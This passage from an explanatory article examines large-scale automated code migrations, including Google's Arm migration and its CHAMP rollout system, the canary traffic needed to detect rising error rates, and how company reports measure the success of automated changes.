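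The method matters most when one change affects the whole codebase. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* gives the example of upgrading a communication library that virtually every Go service at the company uses.

*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan et al., 2025) describes how Google made about 30,000 software packages run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. Rule-based tools, not language models, generated 84% of the 38,156 commits. A system called CHAMP moves each application to Arm gradually and compares its crashes and error rates with those of the x86 copies. If the Arm copies do worse, CHAMP withdraws the application from Arm, files a bug for its owners and tries again in 30 days.

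In one large group of these changes, Google rolled back 1.8% of applications during early testing, 1% after fixing some bugs, and under 0.8% in the final phase. Owners refused 5% of the early changes and 0.6% of the next batch. None refused in the final phase, but by then Google was approving the changes centrally, so owners may not have had the chance to refuse.

The falling rollback rate suggests that the team learned from the early applications. But early results are a poor guide to later ones if a team starts with the easy cases. Google's developers began with small ID migrations, and Corchero and colleagues warn that easy cases may have inflated their early success rates.

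Teams also need a way to undo a rollout. Google can return to an earlier package because each contains nearly everything it needs to run. This is harder once the new code has created data that the old code can't read, such as an ID too large for 32 bits. If the new billing program saves invoices in a new format, the owner should confirm that the old program can still open them before any customer uses the new program.

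### How much traffic does a canary need?

Suppose that the old billing program fails on a share p of requests and the new one on a larger share q. To notice the difference, each version must handle roughly

n = 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

requests. The factor 8.6 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise.

If the program receives a million requests a day and the old version fails on 0.1% of them, the canary has to run for this long:

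| New error rate | Requests per version | With 1% of traffic | With 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,200 | 8 hours | 46 minutes |
| 0.2% | 26,000 | 2.6 days | 6 hours |
| 0.15% | 86,000 | 9 days | 21 hours |
| 0.11% | 1,800,000 | 180 days | 18 days |

A small canary is therefore useful only for finding large problems. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends using one to look for obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes.

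Many services in a large company get much less traffic than this. With 2,000 requests a day, split evenly between the two versions, it would take 26 days to detect a doubling of the error rate. If 100 such services receive the same change and the error rate doubles in all of them, it would take about six hours to detect this in their combined traffic. But if the rate doubles in only one of them, the combined rate hardly changes.

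With a 5% false alarm rate per service, checking 1,000 healthy services would also produce about 50 false alarms. An automatic retry like CHAMP's gives those services a second chance to pass, but a faulty service could also pass the retry by luck.

Comparing error rates misses wrong results that cause no error. A refund that is off by a cent looks like a successful request, so the owner must compare the amounts produced by the old and new code, for example by replaying recorded traffic. Like a recording, a canary release covers only what happens while it is running.

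### What each account counts as success

| Account | Measure of success | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corchero and colleagues | Pull requests that owners merged | 729 of 2,333 | Faults and reversals after merging |
| Spotify and InfoQ | Merged pull requests and time saved | 1,000 merged in 10 days | The number rejected, the judge's accuracy, and faults after merging |
| Ziftci and colleagues | Share of edits by the model, and time saved | 69% of edits; an estimated 50% less time | Measured working time and faults after merging |
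| Nikolov and colleagues | At least 50% less time for the whole job | Estimated 50% for IDs | The long-term effect on quality |
| Christopher and colleagues | Applications that run on Arm without a rollback | Rollbacks fell from 1.8% to under 0.8% | Faults that don't show up in health measurements |

These measures aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies. A merge shows that an owner, or sometimes only an automatic rule, accepted the change. A correct pull request may go unmerged because the team that received it has more urgent work. The time savings are mostly estimates by people who built or used the tools.

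Only the Arm account gives a failure rate for software in operation, and scripts did most of that migration. Even there, the rate of reversed commits cannot be calculated, because Christopher and colleagues count 940 commits for "rollbacks and cleanup", a category that also includes the removal of obsolete code.

These companies could collect the missing figures fairly easily. Bloomberg already tracks each repository's migration, and Google marked its Arm commits with a keyword. Either could follow every merged change for 90 days, count the reversals, urgent fixes and outages traced to it, and compare the total with that for similar repositories not yet migrated.
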